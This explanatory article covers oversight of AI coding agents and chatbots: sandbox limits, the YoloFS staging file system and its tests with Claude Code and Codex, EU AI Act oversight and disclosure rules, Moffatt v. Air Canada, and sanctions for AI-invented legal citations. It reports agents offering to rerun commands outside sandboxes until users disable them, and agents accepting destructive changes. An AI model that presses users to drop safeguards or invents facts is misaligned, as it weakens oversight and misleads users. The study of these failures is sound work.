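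Other designs reduce the harm that a wrong approval can do. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, whoever approved it. It works well if the job fits inside the limits, but Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of jobs that did not. Some sandboxes stopped agents from running tests or building programs. The products then offered to run the command again outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to switch the sandbox off. Agents could also damage files inside the sandbox, because the job required access to them.

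People have more time to notice and fix a problem when an action can be reversed. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how recovery went, 31% of cases were easy to repair and 29% took considerable effort. In the other 40%, users permanently lost some or all of the data. Many programmers rely on Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project, but it doesn't track files outside the project, and the agent can delete the saved versions.

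Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS to fill these gaps. A file system is the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, so it can observe what a command does to them, however harmless the command looks. YoloFS has three main functions:

- **Staging:** the agent works as if its changes were real, but YoloFS holds them separately. The user later sees a list of changed files and decides whether to keep the changes, which the agent cannot do for itself.
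- **Snapshots:** YoloFS saves the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what changed. The agent can return to an earlier state and try something else.
- **Permission by file:** some harm is irreversible, because nobody can make an attacker forget a password. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command opens a file in a sensitive place, and the prompt names the file.

In the earlier example of a malicious package, YoloFS would let the build start, then ask the user whether the build may read their login key. That question is much easier to answer than whether to approve the build command. YoloFS would hold back any changes the build made until the user had seen them.

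The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one command meant to format code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage in eight tasks and restored the files without help.

In the remaining three tasks, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of publishing software. YoloFS was still holding the changes back, so a user could have rejected them. The experiment had no human users, so it cannot show how many would have noticed. When the coding agent Codex asked whether it could run the same commands outside its sandbox, the researchers did not count the request as a success, because a user might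 have said yes. A user might also have accepted the changes in these three tasks.

The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so any list of changes was short. A real session might alter hundreds of files, and a user who skims the final list could approve any harmful changes all at once. Still, she would make one decision instead of dozens, and she would see what had happened to her files instead of a command she might not understand.

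YoloFS also reduced interruptions on 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. The table shows how often the user had to respond, on average. A program played the user and approved every request.

| Where the file was | Claude Code alone | Claude Code with YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 0.8 | 0 |
| Outside the project | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| All tasks, including those that used links to other folders | 0.9 | 0.4 |

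Claude Code completed 98% of the tasks without YoloFS and 99% with it. YoloFS reduced interruptions mostly for work inside the project, where mistakes are easy to undo. Codex interrupted the user just as rarely, at 0.4 times per task, by running commands in its sandbox first.

A file system cannot undo a sent email or a payment. An email agent could imitate staging by holding each message for ten minutes before sending it, but this helps only if someone checks the outbox in that time.

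### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include remote biometric identification and AI in some regulated products, but probably not an ordinary email assistant. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

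Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system. This requirement covers skepticism but not verification, as those terms were used earlier, and several experiments made people more skeptical without changing what they relied on. A provider might therefore satisfy this clause with a training slide, even if overseers still missed most errors. It is less clear whether such a system would count as "effectively" overseen.

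For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, border control, migration and asylum. If each person independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch three quarters, but they catch fewer if the same lookalikes fool them both.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates for the high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with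 the law. The standards could therefore determine how much Article 14 achieves, for example by requiring providers to measure how many planted errors overseers catch.

Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea". The researcher Ben Green wants institutions to do more of the work. Under his proposal, summarised in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system, then submit it to democratic review. The main check would then happen before the system is in use, when nobody is rushing to finish a task.

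Article 50 deals with disclosure and covers far more products. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to make sure people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made them.

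Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission expects disclosure to help people adjust their trust, but a banner that only identified a chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Article 50 does not require companies to tell users where a system tends to fail.

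Publishers do not have to label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. For this exemption, the Commission defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by a person with relevant knowledge, and a spell-check does not count. Few approvals of permission prompts would meet that definition.

### An airline's chatbot

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed him about refunds under the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. He trusted the chatbot and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused. Its representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had also linked to the bereavement travel page, according to Business Law Today.

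In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal held that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used its chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The claimant, Moffatt, received $650.88 in damages.

Air Canada also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

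Moffatt had a working link to the correct information, so researchers in many of the citation experiments would have recorded him as a user who failed to check. The tribunal still held the company responsible for its chatbot's incorrect answer. Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection.

The ruling has limited reach because the sum was small and the case concerned advice that a company gave to its own customer. It does not settle who pays when a user approves an agent's action that turns out to be harmful. A company could argue that the user consented by clicking, and the user could reply that the prompt did not show her what she was consenting to.

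### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have been much harder on professionals. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in June 2023 for citing cases that an AI system had made up. In 2024 a Canadian judge ordered a lawyer who had cited fictitious cases in a custody dispute to pay costs and audit all her files. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts treat such citations as a professional's failure to check and do not accept the tool's error as an excuse.

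Judges have lost patience with AI-invented citations as the problem has become well known. One judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented cases waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money. Some courts now put the duty to check citations in writing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

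The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of these cases. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. It had listed 1,434 in mid-May, so it grew by about five cases a day.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, so the total is not a count of lawyers who received a penalty. The database misses every invented citation that no court noticed. Because nobody knows how many filings involve AI, the growth doesn't show whether lawyers have become more or less careful.

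### Does a warning shift the blame?

Critics can argue that warnings and permission prompts protect the company more than the user. A company that prints "check important info" under every answer leaves the checking to its users. It can point to that notice when something goes wrong, and a record of the user's approval is even more useful for this purpose.

Often the user cannot realistically make the check, for example when a permission prompt does not show the script it would run. The company can test its product thousands of times, learn where it fails and change it, but it has less reason to do so if users bear the losses.

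Advertising strengthens this objection, because a company can hardly blame customers for believing what it told them. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay that included a $193,000 penalty. The company had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

Some users have a duty to verify, and AI does not remove it. A lawyer who files a brief answers to the court for its contents. She has the training and usually the databases to look up a case, and the check may take only a few minutes. Skipping it can harm her client, her opponent and the court. She also can't rely on a specialized tool instead of checking, because a 2025 article that UNC Law Library cites found that AI research tools built for lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

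This reply is convincing when the user is a lawyer, but its reasons do not apply to everyone who clicks "approve". It is fair to blame a person for a missed check if she knew the check was hers, could see the evidence, and had the skill and time to judge it. A lawyer who cites an invented case meets all of these conditions. Moffatt did not meet the first, because he had no particular reason to think he had to check an airline's statement about its own fares.

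Responsibility is harder to assign when the user is a programmer. A programmer who doesn't read a request to delete an entire disk before approving it is in much the same position as the lawyer. But if she approves a routine build command, more of the responsibility belongs to the company that designed the prompt, and to an employer who let the agent run outside a sandbox, because the prompt doesn't show her what matters, even though she is a professional too. The case for holding the maker responsible is stronger in auto mode, where the maker's classifier decides whether to approve an action and the user may never see it.

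Blaming the right person also does not prevent further errors. Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before AI, yet Charlotin's database contains more than 2,000 cases. If software first checked that every cited case exists, lawyers would have more time to read the real ones and judge whether they support their arguments.
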